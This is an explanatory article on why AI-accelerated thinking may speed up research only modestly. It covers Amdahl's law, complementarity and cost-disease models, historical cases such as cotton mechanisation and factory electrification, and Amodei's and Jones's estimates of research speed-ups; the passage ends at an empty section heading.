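# Bottlenecks to technological progress when AI speeds up thinking

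## What is a bottleneck, and why can speeding up one step change so little?

A bottleneck is a step or input that limits the output of a whole process because it is slow or in short supply. The word comes from the neck of a bottle, which limits how fast liquid can leave, however wide the body is. Engineers apply the idea to factories and computers, and economists apply it to whole economies. It also matters for what artificial intelligence (AI) can do for technology, because AI speeds up only some of the work of invention. Reading, calculating, writing and programming are the main tasks that become much faster. Other tasks, such as growing cells, building an industrial plant or waiting for a regulator, still take roughly as long as before.

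Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2024 that people should ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much extra progress comes from extra thinking ability when everything else stays the same. The economist Benjamin Jones built a model of research around that question in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). The returns could be large or small, depending mostly on the steps that extra thinking does not speed up.

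By late 2026, the steps that AI speeds up had become much faster. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks a "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months on METR's original chart. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and was above the earlier trend (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Both measures need careful interpretation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. AI models also designed evaluations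 for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that models handle far shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks imply.

### Five kinds of bottleneck

Some processes take a fixed time that money can't shorten. Cells need a certain amount of time to divide, and a five-year survival rate takes five years to observe. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) points out that even a "self-driving" laboratory, where robots run experiments that software has chosen, can only schedule its work around the cells' intrinsic limits.

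Scarce physical inputs are different, because having more of them would help. Charles Jones (2026) gives two examples in his slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the supply chains of the Covid-19 years and ASML's machines, which chip factories depend on. A second machine would add capacity at once, but somebody has to build it first.

Then there is missing data: nobody has yet made the observation that would settle the matter. A mathematician can check a proof with what is already on the page, whereas a biologist with a promising hypothesis needs results that do not exist yet. For this reason *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects formal and theoretical fields to gain most from AI at first. Experimental fields would follow to the extent that they can make validation faster. (Theory is not free either, since some recent results took a lot of paid computing.)

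Limited human attention is an easily overlooked bottleneck because work that looks automated can still depend on it. In an essay with the same title as his slides, Charles Jones observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. The computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still decides which matrix is worth inverting. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models this with tasks in which a human has to think through whatever is new, and that part can't be divided among AI agents, however many there are.

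The last kind is required permission. Benjamin Jones describes an economist who wants to use administrative data from the US government. She must propose the project, get approval from the Census, work through a special data centre and complete a disclosure process at the end. Better statistical software would help her with the analysis but would not get her approved any sooner.

Real projects combine these kinds of bottleneck. A clinical trial has a fixed follow-up period, needs suitable patients who are in limited supply, exists to produce missing data, and needs permission at the start and at the end. Distinguishing the kinds is still useful because they have different remedies. Money can buy a second machine but can't make cells divide faster, and a change in the law can shorten an approval without producing any new measurements.

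### Amdahl's law

The standard way to calculate how much slow steps limit overall speed comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), then an engineer at IBM, argued against the trend of building faster computers by running many processors side by side. About 40 per cent of the instructions in ordinary production runs managed data, and this work seemed to require doing one step after another. He thought a specialised machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its original size. This work alone would then limit a computer to between five and seven times its sequential speed. He concluded that effort spent on parallel speed was wasted unless sequential speed rose by nearly as much.

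Amdahl's paper contains no equation. The modern form, which Hill and Marty (2007) set out in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* with slightly different letters, is:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the improved step's share of the original total time, *s* is how many times faster that step has become, and *S* is the overall speed-up, meaning the old total time divided by the new one. If the old total time is 1, the untouched steps still take 1 − *p*, and the improved step now takes *p*/*s* instead of *p*. The new total is therefore (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, and *S* is 1 divided by that total. As *s* grows without limit, *p*/*s* approaches zero and *S* approaches 1/(1 − *p*), so the limit on the overall speed-up depends only on the share of the original time taken by the untouched steps.

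A hypothetical project takes ten years, with three spent on thinking, five on experiments and two on approval. AI speeds up only the thinking, so p, the share of the original time that AI speeds up, is 0.3.

| Case | Thinking (years) | Experiments (years) | Approval (years) | Total (years) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Thinking 10 times faster | 0.3 | 5 | 2 | 7.3 | 1.37 |
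| Thinking 100 times faster | 0.03 | 5 | 2 | 7.03 | 1.42 |
| Thinking takes no time | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1.43 |
| Thinking 100 times faster, experiments in half the time | 0.03 | 2.5 | 2 | 4.53 | 2.21 |

Nearly all of the gain from faster thinking comes from the first factor of ten. Going from ten times faster to a hundred times faster saves about three more months, and making thinking instantaneous saves another eleven days. Once thinking takes no time, further progress in AI can shorten this project only by speeding up the other steps.

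The last row shows that once thinking is fast, speeding up whatever is still slow makes a bigger proportional difference. Halving the time spent on experiments in the original project would have cut ten years to seven and a half, a speed-up of 1.33. Halving it once thinking is fast cuts 7.03 years to 4.53, a speed-up of 1.55, because experiments now fill 71 per cent of the remaining time.

As more of a job is sped up, the small share that stays slow matters more. Hill and Marty calculate that if 99 per cent of a computation can run in parallel, 1,024 processors make it 91 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 100 times faster. If only 90 per cent can run in parallel, the limit is 10 times. Similarly, if AI speeds up nine tenths of a job, the limit on the overall gain is rather modest, but speeding up each further part of the last tenth raises that limit a lot.

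*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula outside computing, to chip design. If writing candidate designs takes 20 per cent of the time and AI does that part 20 times faster, the whole job goes only 1.235 times faster. The paper makes clear that the 20 per cent is an assumption. In real design work, steps also overlap instead of running in sequence. AI may speed up debugging and verification too, in which case *p*, the share of the work that AI speeds up, is larger than 20 per cent.

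People disagree mainly about that last point. The table assumes that better thinking cannot shorten the five years of experiments. But a better thinker might run fewer experiments, choose more informative ones or see that a whole series is unnecessary. If so, some of the time counted as laboratory work really depended on thinking, and nobody can work out the right value of *p* from a project calendar. Amdahl noted that computer designers had got past one obstacle after another, and he did not think that obstacles were permanent. But he said of the current ones, "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks."

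### Latency and throughput

So far, "faster" has meant that one project finishes sooner. The time a project takes from start to finish is its latency. Throughput is the number of projects finished per year, and either can change without the other. If a project takes ten years, ten teams working side by side can finish ten per decade instead of one, but each still takes ten years. Extra teams cannot shorten a project because its steps depend on one another. Nobody can test a design that does not exist yet, or approve a product before the results are in.

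Parallel work helps within a step made up of independent trials. For example, a company can screen a thousand compounds at once. But parallel work does not help when each result determines what to try next.

Latency is the total time for all the steps, including the waits between them, while the step with the least capacity limits throughput. Suppose the ten teams share a laboratory that has room for five projects at a time, and each project takes five years there. The laboratory completes an average of one project a year. If AI lets the teams send it ten designs a year, it still completes only one, and the queue grows by nine each year. Later projects wait longer, so they take longer overall than before. A second laboratory of the same size would double throughput, but each project would still spend five years in the laboratory.

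*The Novelty Bottleneck* also draws on two other rules from computing. Brooks's law holds that adding people to a late project increases the burden of communication, so extra people may not help at all. Gustafson's law gives more reason for optimism, because it drops Amdahl's assumption that the job is fixed and considers how much more work extra processors could do in the same time. By that reasoning, AI agents could let an organisation solve many more routine problems a year without solving any one hard, novel problem sooner.

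### Complements, O-rings and the cost disease

Economists describe the dependence between steps, or between any other inputs, by how easily one can replace another. Two inputs are substitutes when more of one can make up for less of the other, as gas heating can for oil heating. They are complements when each is worth little without the other, like a lorry and its driver. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which users shift the mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. When it is above one, users switch readily to whichever input has become cheaper, and having more of that input can raise output a lot. When it is below one, they can't switch readily, and the scarce input limits output. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions.

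Jones and Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), use the term "weak links" for the case where the elasticity of substitution among tasks is below one. A weak link is an essential task that abundant output of other tasks cannot replace. Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of one half, because the overall speed it gives is the harmonic mean of the speeds of the steps, weighted by their original shares of the time. Bottlenecks can be stronger than this in Benjamin Jones's model of research, up to the limit where the weakest task alone sets the pace.

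The elasticity of substitution also differs between stages of production. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* models inputs along the production chain as complements and final goods as highly substitutable. For example, a diner can easily choose fish over beef, but the kitchen needs a stove to cook either.

Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, gave the classic account of complementary tasks. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one of them, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer considers a product that requires *n* tasks. The quality of a worker at a task, *q*, is the share of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, when that worker does it. Expected output is

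E(y) = k^α (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) nB

where *k* is capital, α governs how much capital contributes, and *B* is output per worker with one unit of capital if everyone performs perfectly. The important part is the multiplication. Ten tasks at 95 per cent quality each give a product worth about 60 per cent of the maximum. If nine are perfect and the tenth is at 50 per cent, the product is worth half, and no further effort on the nine can change that.

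Because the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, fixing the weak task also becomes more valuable as the others improve. Raising its quality from 50 to 60 per cent adds about 6 per cent of the maximum value when the other nine tasks are at 95 per cent, and 10 per cent when they are perfect. This is the same effect as in the last row of the table, with quality in place of time. Kremer shows that when tasks are done in sequence, the most skilled workers belong at the later stages, because a late mistake ruins more finished work.

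His model assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within one production chain, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one. That assumption sometimes fails for AI. A system that produces a hundred attempts can match one careful expert if somebody can quickly pick out the good attempt. If picking it out is slow, checking becomes the bottleneck.

The other classic paper, Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), is about costs. It divides the economy into "progressive" activities, where output per hour of work keeps rising, and activities where it rises only now and then. An extreme example of the second kind is a half-hour horn quintet, which takes two and a half hours of human labour however advanced the rest of the economy becomes. Wages in the two sectors have to move roughly together, because musicians would otherwise leave for factory jobs. If wages and factory productivity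 both rise by 2 per cent a year, the cost of a manufactured good stays flat while the cost of a concert rises by 2 per cent a year, without limit. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

Baumol then considered an economy that keeps the outputs of the two sectors in fixed proportion. More and more workers must move to the slow sector, and growth falls towards zero. If the workforce is constant and split evenly at the start, and productivity grows only in the fast sector, at 2 per cent a year, his formula gives total output growth of 1 per cent a year at first, about 0.5 per cent after fifty years and about 0.2 per cent after a hundred. By then, 88 per cent of workers are in the slow sector. Output never reaches twice its starting level, and faster progress in the fast sector brings it close to that limit sooner without raising the limit. This is Amdahl's law, with the fast sector's initial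 share of workers as *p* and its gain in productivity as *s*.

The result depends on the proportion staying fixed. Baumol showed that if demand responds enough to price, the slow activity shrinks and may vanish, as the running of large stately houses nearly had by the 1960s. People may also switch to a substitute. Baumol counted the mass media as a near substitute for live performance, one that raised productivity spectacularly. The five horn players are no longer a bottleneck for a listener who is content with the broadcast.

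## What happened in the past when one part of an industry sped up?

The best-known case is the British cotton industry. Before the machines, families often divided textile work at home, with children washing and carding (combing out) the fibres, women spinning them into yarn, and men weaving the yarn into cloth, according to World History Encyclopedia. Weaving needed much less labour than the earlier steps. In the wool trade, each weaver needed perhaps three spinners to supply him, and each spinner needed three carders, according to IET's *The eccentric engineer the law of unintended consequences*. A weaver therefore depended on twelve other people, and would need twelve more if he doubled his speed.

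### The cotton sequence

In 1733 John Kay invented the flying shuttle. A shuttle carries thread crosswise through the threads stretched on a loom. Weavers had passed it through by hand until Kay added a cord that let them jerk it across much faster. In the traditional account, weavers then ran short of yarn, spinners' pay rose, and inventors turned to spinning. Styles, a historian of textiles, dates James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, which let one person work several spindles at once, to 1764–6. Richard Arkwright patented his water frame in 1769, and Samuel Crompton's mule of 1779 combined the designs of the jenny and the water frame.

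Harold Catling, in *The Spinning Mule* (1970), estimated that hand spinners in India took more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton. Crompton's mule took about 2,000 hours, power-assisted mules of the mid-1790s about 300, and Richard Roberts's self-acting mule of 1825 about 135. The fifteenfold gain after Crompton's mule came from improving a machine that already existed. Maw (2021), in *After the great inventions*, cites Joel Mokyr's argument that such improvements, or "micro-inventions", kept Britain's early gains from petering out.

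Yarn was now plentiful, but there were too few people to weave it. Merchants competed for hand-loom weavers, who earned well for some years. Plain weaving was easy to learn, so many others took up the trade. By the statistician George Henry Wood's estimates, Britain had about 240,000 hand-loom cotton weavers in 1820. But by then their average pay had already fallen to about 8 shillings a week, from about 20 in 1806, and by 1830 it was little more than 6.

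The early part of that fall had more to do with newcomers crowding into hand-loom weaving, where workers had been scarce, than with power looms. Edward Baines, in his 1835 history of the industry, put the number of power looms at about 2,400 in 1813, 14,000 in 1820 and 100,000 in 1833. Power looms then replaced most of the hand-loom weavers, and only about 40,000 weavers were left by 1850.

Edmund Cartwright had patented a power loom in 1785, so power looms took nearly fifty years to reach Baines's figure of 100,000. Early power looms broke threads, and somebody had to keep stopping the looms to stiffen the threads with paste. The weavers' falling pay probably delayed the change too, since a machine saves less money when it replaces low-paid workers.

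Faster spinning also increased demand for raw cotton. The cotton that grew well across the inland American South had seeds that clung to the fibre, and a person could clean only about a pound of it a day by hand. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 could clean about fifty pounds a day. The American crop grew from roughly 1.5 million pounds in 1790 to about 2 billion in 1860.

The gin cleaned cotton, but people still had to plant and pick it, and slaveholders met the demand by forcing more people to do so. The US census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and nearly 4 million in 1860. Slaveholders and traders moved about a million people from the older slave states to the new cotton lands. The gin made slavery far more profitable, though slavery was much older than the gin and lasted because governments protected it. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode estimate that the amount one person picked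 in a day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862. They mainly credit new varieties of cotton, whereas the historian Edward Baptist puts more weight on violence against the pickers. Machines did not take over picking until after the Second World War.

### Disputes over the causes

The first step in the traditional account is the weakest. Weavers in Lancashire, the centre of the cotton industry, made little use of Kay's flying shuttle before Hargreaves built the jenny. It would not have helped them much, because its main advantage was on wide looms and most cotton cloth was narrow. If so, the shuttle can hardly have caused the shortage that the jenny relieved.

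Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, instead uses relative prices to explain why the spinning jenny was developed in Britain. A jenny saved labour, so it was worth buying only where wages were high compared with the price of equipment. Allen calculates that it was profitable in Britain but not in France or India, so it was worth developing only in Britain.

In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, Humphries and Schneider use records of spinners' output and earnings to test the argument about wages. They find that hand spinning was low-paid work for women and children, and that pay rose little before the machines arrived. This counts against Allen's explanation, which requires spinners to have been expensive. It also fits poorly with the traditional account, since a severe shortage of yarn should have pushed up spinners' pay.

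The dispute is mostly about what started the sequence. The evidence for the later links is stronger. Cheap yarn came before the boom in hand weaving, and British demand for cotton came before the expansion of the American crop.

### Technical imbalances and reverse salients

In *The Direction of Technological Change* (1969), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg suggested that a "technical imbalance" often explains why inventors worked on a particular step at a particular time. When one part of a connected process improves, the other parts prevent the firm from getting the full benefit, and engineers can see exactly where the problem is. Rosenberg thought that prices alone could not explain inventors' choices, because a firm always wants to cut costs and gains equally from a pound saved on labour or on materials.

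High-speed steel is his clearest example. At the Paris Exposition of 1900, Frederick Taylor and his associates showed tools made from it that cut at 80 to 100 feet a minute. The previous maximum for heavy cuts in hard metal had been 18 to 22 feet a minute. Existing lathes could neither run that fast nor withstand the strain, so manufacturers redesigned the machines' frames, gears and controls within about a decade. Some of the new parts went well beyond what the steel required. For instance, lever-operated gear changes replaced the old pulleys and made the machines useful for other jobs.

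Rosenberg also found cases where strikes led to inventions. Manchester manufacturers asked Roberts for a self-acting mule because their skilled spinners were on strike. William Fairbairn devised a riveting machine during a boilermakers' strike, and by his account two men and a boy could then fix as many rivets in an hour as three men and a boy used to fix in a twelve-hour day. Any input that might suddenly become unavailable can attract inventors' attention, as a slow machine does.

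An imbalance doesn't always lead to a solution. Rosenberg thought the mechanism worked less well in farming, because a farmer who noticed a problem usually lacked the training to solve it. Many agricultural problems had to wait for specialists such as geneticists and soil chemists. In a contest between technologies, one side can also lose. Armourers responded to firearms with thicker plate, until a suit made in 1588 weighed over 100 pounds without the leg pieces. By the mid-1600s, most infantry had given up metal armour.

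Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, applied a similar idea to whole systems in *Networks of Power* (1983), his history of electricity supply. He borrowed the military term "salient", a bulge in a front line, and used "reverse salient" for a part of a growing system that has fallen behind and holds back the whole. In electricity these parts included generators, transformers, lamps and motors. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), several inventors often solved the same problem independently at about the same time. This is reasonable evidence that the state of the system influenced which problems they worked on.

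Inventors still have to turn a lagging part into a problem they can work on, and they may choose the wrong problem. Thomas Edison's direct current could reach only the central districts of towns, because longer wires lost too much energy. TU Delft's *Systems Approach* (2010) lists two ways to frame this, as a need for better transmission or as a need for cheap small power stations. The bottleneck disappeared mainly because others replaced Edison's system with a rival one that used alternating current, which can travel at high voltage, with transformers to lower the voltage where people use it.

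### Factory electrification

Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, but the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s. The delay had a lot to do with how factories were laid out. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) used this delay to explain why computers had by then done so little for measured productivity.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the old arrangement, in which a steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines below. Machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day, even when only a few machines were in use, and friction in them used up between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

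At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. In the 1890s some moved to "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a group of machines. The last step was "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Factories then no longer needed the shafts, so managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead.

Saving power mattered little by itself, because energy was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of production. By the same reasoning as Amdahl's law, even free energy would have cut costs by no more than that. The larger gain came from the new layout. Devine cites a 1901 summary in which manufacturers often reported 20 or 30 per cent more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers.

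The table combines Devine's figures for American manufacturing with the 1919 electric share from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999). Both productivity columns are indexed to 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric share of power for machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
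| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | about 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1909 and 1919, electricity's share of factory power doubled, but output per hour rose by only 12 per cent and output per unit of capital fell. In the next decade, output per hour rose by 72 per cent. Electricity's share of power was a poor guide to productivity gains because a motor that turned an old shaft counted the same as a motor in a redesigned factory.

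Engineers knew the advantages by 1901, but owners waited, mainly, David argues, because their existing factories still worked and replacing them would not have paid. David and Wright add that electricity became much cheaper only after 1914–17, when regional utilities with large power stations took over from small local plants. New layouts also needed people who could design them, and Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes David on how long it took for enough architects and engineers to gain experience with the new approach. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms a reason to build new plants.

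The surge had causes besides electricity. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed, and David and Wright calculate that industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective and kept workers for longer. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) reports estimates that electrification contributed between a quarter and a half of the decade's growth in manufacturing productivity.

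Damron's own evidence is more direct, because he compares individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. For cotton mills, he follows the same mills over time, so permanent differences between mills do not distort the result. Factories that electrified became more productive than those that did not. Extra capital and energy explain only a little of the rise in output per worker, and night shifts and better products do not explain it either. This fits David's emphasis on reorganisation.

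The delays also fit this pattern, though Damron finds causes besides old equipment. Factories using water power, in which owners had already invested heavily, were slower to switch to electricity than those using steam. Corporations electrified more readily than partnerships and individual owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Being near a hydroelectric plant also helped, but only within about 30 kilometres.

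### What the cases have in common

In each case, speeding up one step made another the constraint, which then attracted money, workers or inventors. How quickly the new constraint was removed depended largely on who had to act. Lathe makers could see the problem high-speed steel created and fix it in their own workshops. It was even easier for bicycle makers, who borrowed a better drill from gun-making when a new tool shaped the outside of wheel hubs faster than their drills could bore the inside. Electrification was slower because thousands of owners had to give up equipment that still worked, and utilities, lenders and architects also had to act. The power loom and the cotton picker had to handle fragile material, and cheap labour weakened the reason to develop them.

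People can also relieve a constraint in ways that do great harm. More hand-loom weavers and more enslaved workers each raised output without a new machine for the step that limited it.

Historians chose these cases because they knew the outcomes, so the cases are weak evidence about how often bottlenecks are overcome. An imbalance that nobody fixed produces no famous invention, and Rosenberg himself wrote that "historical examples by themselves prove nothing". Steam power does suggest that electricity was not the only technology with long delays. According to IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam's gains in Britain came only after 1830, partly because the sectors that used it were at first too small to have much effect on the whole economy.

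The order of events is a better guide to AI than the length of the delays. Factory owners waited partly because their buildings and engines had years of use left. A firm can run AI on computers it already owns, so that cause should be weaker, but the firm may still have to reorganise its work before it gains much.

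## How much would abundant machine intelligence speed up research?

Amodei's question about the marginal returns to intelligence comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on what AI might achieve if things go well. He imagines an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

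He thinks five factors would limit the speedup. Cells, animals, hardware and people respond at their own speed, and many experiments have to be done in sequence. Data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that a much better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out some shortcuts. Finally, physics sets absolute limits, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

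Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen with time, so he expects slow steps to hold intelligence back heavily at first and less later. For example, AI might develop cell experiments that replace animal experiments, or help build a bigger accelerator.

### The forecast for biology

Amodei guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold acceleration. He reasons that about one major discovery a year arguably drives more than half of progress in the field. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

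He gives three reasons. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that success depends more on skill than on luck or long experiments. Many of the discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to repurpose it for editing genes. Successful projects also often started small, without massive funding.

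This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Early success brings a scientist money and staff, which could also explain why the same names recur. CRISPR's potential is also much easier to see now than when it was one of many oddities of bacteria.

Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. Both would speed up progress at least a hundredfold, but experiments and new equipment take time and need several rounds, and this delay uses up much more of one year than of ten. He thinks AI could raise throughput enormously by running projects in parallel, but could not cut latency nearly as much.

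### Jones's model of research

Benjamin Jones puts numbers on Amodei's question by modeling a laboratory that tries to make as much progress as possible on a fixed budget. People can do all of its many research tasks, and machines can do some of them. The laboratory uses a machine wherever one gets more done per dollar than a person. "Machines" includes microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI.

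The effect of AI then depends on three things: the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The last is a number called θ (theta), which determines how the outputs of the tasks combine:

progress is proportional to (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Here *r* is the output of one task. If θ is 1, this is the ordinary average, and high output on one task makes up for low output on another. If θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is much closer to the lowest values. In a talk, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones gave the example of a project where half the tasks have a productivity of one and the other half become infinitely productive. The harmonic mean of one and infinity is only two. As θ falls further, the weakest tasks matter even more.

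Suppose machines get better at the tasks they already do. Jones's formula for the speed-up, with slightly different letters, is:

η = (1 − x(1 − λ^(−b)))^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

- η (eta) is how many times faster progress becomes immediately after the change.
- λ (lambda) is how many times more productive the machines become.
- *x* is the share of research spending that went to machines before the change.
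- *b* is θ in a more convenient form. When θ is −1, *b* is one half.

With θ at −1, the formula simplifies to:

η = 1 / (1 − x(1 − 1/√λ))²

Official statistics for the US and other OECD countries put labour at about two thirds of research spending, so Jones usually sets *x* at one third. Progress is then 1.68 times as fast if machines become 10 times as productive, 2.04 times as fast if they become 100 times as productive, and 2.25 times as fast if they become infinitely productive.

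The 2.25 is the product of two gains of 1.5. With θ at −1, each task delays the project in proportion to one divided by the task's output, much as slow steps add to a project's length. When the laboratory spends its budget optimally, a task's share of the total delay equals its share of the spending. Machine tasks take a third of the budget at the start, so they account for a third of the delay. If they become instantaneous and free, two thirds of the delay remains and research goes 1.5 times as fast, as Amdahl's law would predict. The laboratory can also move the money it spent on machines to the remaining tasks, which then get 1.5 times as much money and go 1.5 times as fast.

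Even 2.25 is too high for AI alone, because much of the spending in *x* pays for buildings, materials and instruments. If AI can do only half of the current machine tasks, being infinitely productive at that half removes a sixth of the burden instead of a third, and progress becomes 1.44 times as fast. That would still matter a great deal if it lasted. Jones calculates that growth of 2.6 per cent a year would make people about 50 times as rich after 150 years. At the current 1.8 per cent, they would be about 15 times as rich.

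These results depend heavily on θ. The limit of 2.25 rises to 3.4 if θ is −0.5 and falls to 1.8 if θ is −2. If θ is zero, there is no limit. The limit never falls below 1.5, however strong the bottlenecks are, because the laboratory can always spend the money it saves.

### What happens when AI takes over more tasks

So far, people have kept all the tasks they do now. The speed-up can be much larger if AI also takes over some of those. Jones assumes for illustration that machines do half of all research tasks at the start. With θ still at −1 and *x* at one third, his formula reduces to:

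speed-up = (3 / (2ρ + (2 − ρ)/√λ))²

Here ρ (rho) is the share of today's human tasks that people still do afterwards. The first term in the denominator, 2ρ, is the burden of those tasks. The second term is the burden of the machine tasks. There are more of these as ρ falls, but each adds less to the burden as λ rises. The table gives the results.

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Machine productivity unchanged | 10 times higher | 100 times higher | Infinite |
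|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | No limit |

Once machines are very productive, widening the range of tasks they do helps more than improving them further. If machines are already 100 times as productive and AI has taken over no human tasks, making them infinitely productive only raises the speed-up from 2.0 to 2.25. Letting them take over a quarter of the human tasks instead raises it to 3.4.

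The largest numbers in the table apply only if every machine in the laboratory improves, including the telescopes and centrifuges. Jones warns that they are harder to reach if AI does only some of the machine tasks. Suppose again that AI can do only half of those tasks and the equipment for the other half doesn't improve. If AI takes over 90 per cent of human tasks, the limit then falls from 225 to about 18. Even if AI did everything that people do now, the unimproved equipment would limit progress to 36 times its current speed.

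Jones defines "transformative AI" as AI that makes progress ten times as fast, the same acceleration that Amodei forecasts for biology. If θ is −1, AI must take over slightly more than half of human research tasks to achieve this, however well it performs them. If it takes over 80 per cent, machines need to be only about ten times as productive as today's.

Amodei and Jones reach different conclusions, but both think slow steps limit what intelligence can do. Amodei has in mind a "virtual biologist" that does nearly everything biologists do, not just a tool for analysing data. It would run experiments either by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people what to do. In Jones's model, an experiment that a robot performs is a machine task, whereas one that a graduate student performs on AI's instructions is still a human task and still slow. So the forecast for biology depends a lot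 on how much bench work robots can take over.

The speedup will differ between fields. Jones expects enormous gains in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design, and possibly modest gains where experiments are a large share of the work, as in drug development or particle physics.

### Evidence on the strength of bottlenecks

The main estimate of θ comes from Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*. They used citations to measure the impact of individual researchers and inventors and of their teams, and estimated how team members' abilities combine. They found θ below zero in each of the hundreds of fields they analysed, and about −1 in the median field. At θ = −1, a pair of researchers rated 10 and 1 would do about as well as two researchers each rated 1.8. An ordinary average would put the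 pair at 5.5.

But that study compares people, not machines. A weak colleague may harm a paper by making mistakes or taking up other people's time, and that harm may be a poor guide to what happens when a team gets a far better tool. Researchers also differ from one another much less than today's machines differ from infinitely productive ones, so applying the estimate to AI means extrapolating far beyond the data. Jones acknowledges that the study is about people but argues that the same analytical principles apply to machines.

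This uncertainty matters most when AI does most tasks. If AI takes over 90 per cent of human tasks and machines become infinitely productive, the limit rises from 225 to 3,375 with a θ of −0.5 and falls to 58 with a θ of −2.

Jones suggests estimating θ directly with AI benchmarks, by experimentally varying how much work goes into each task. PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI systems replicate machine-learning papers, already divides 20 papers into 8,316 tasks that can be graded separately. Estimating θ requires more than an overall percentage, which is an ordinary average and can hide the failure of an essential task.

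He also suggests a simpler test, asking whether progress exploded when some important task became vastly easier. Economists rely heavily on regression, a statistical method that requires inverting a matrix. Jones says inverting one large matrix by hand would take him his entire life, while his computer does it in a minute. Yet economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as much. Telescopes and microscopes improved on human eyesight just as dramatically, but astronomers still struggle to explain dark matter.

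These examples are good evidence that bottlenecks exist, but they are a poor guide to how strong the bottlenecks are. As Jones concedes, nobody has a clear measure of the rate of progress in economics. Economists before computers also did not spend a third of their budgets inverting large matrices by hand, since they mostly worked on questions that did not require it. If a task takes only 1 per cent of spending, making it free adds about 2 per cent to progress when θ is −1 and about 3 per cent when θ is −0.5. A small effect may therefore mean that the task was a small part of the work, rather than that the bottlenecks were especially strong.

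In a comment on the paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall (2025) discussed particle physics, where computers also made key tasks radically faster. According to Jones, she found that people still do a large share of the important work, partly because new tools can create new tasks for them. Amodei described a different problem, the lack of accelerator data. Better AI could take over some of the new human tasks, but it could not supply that data by itself. The field's plan for using AI, *Building an AI-native Research Ecosystem for Experimental Particle Physics* (2026), accordingly relies on current and planned experimental facilities.

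### Redesigning research around AI

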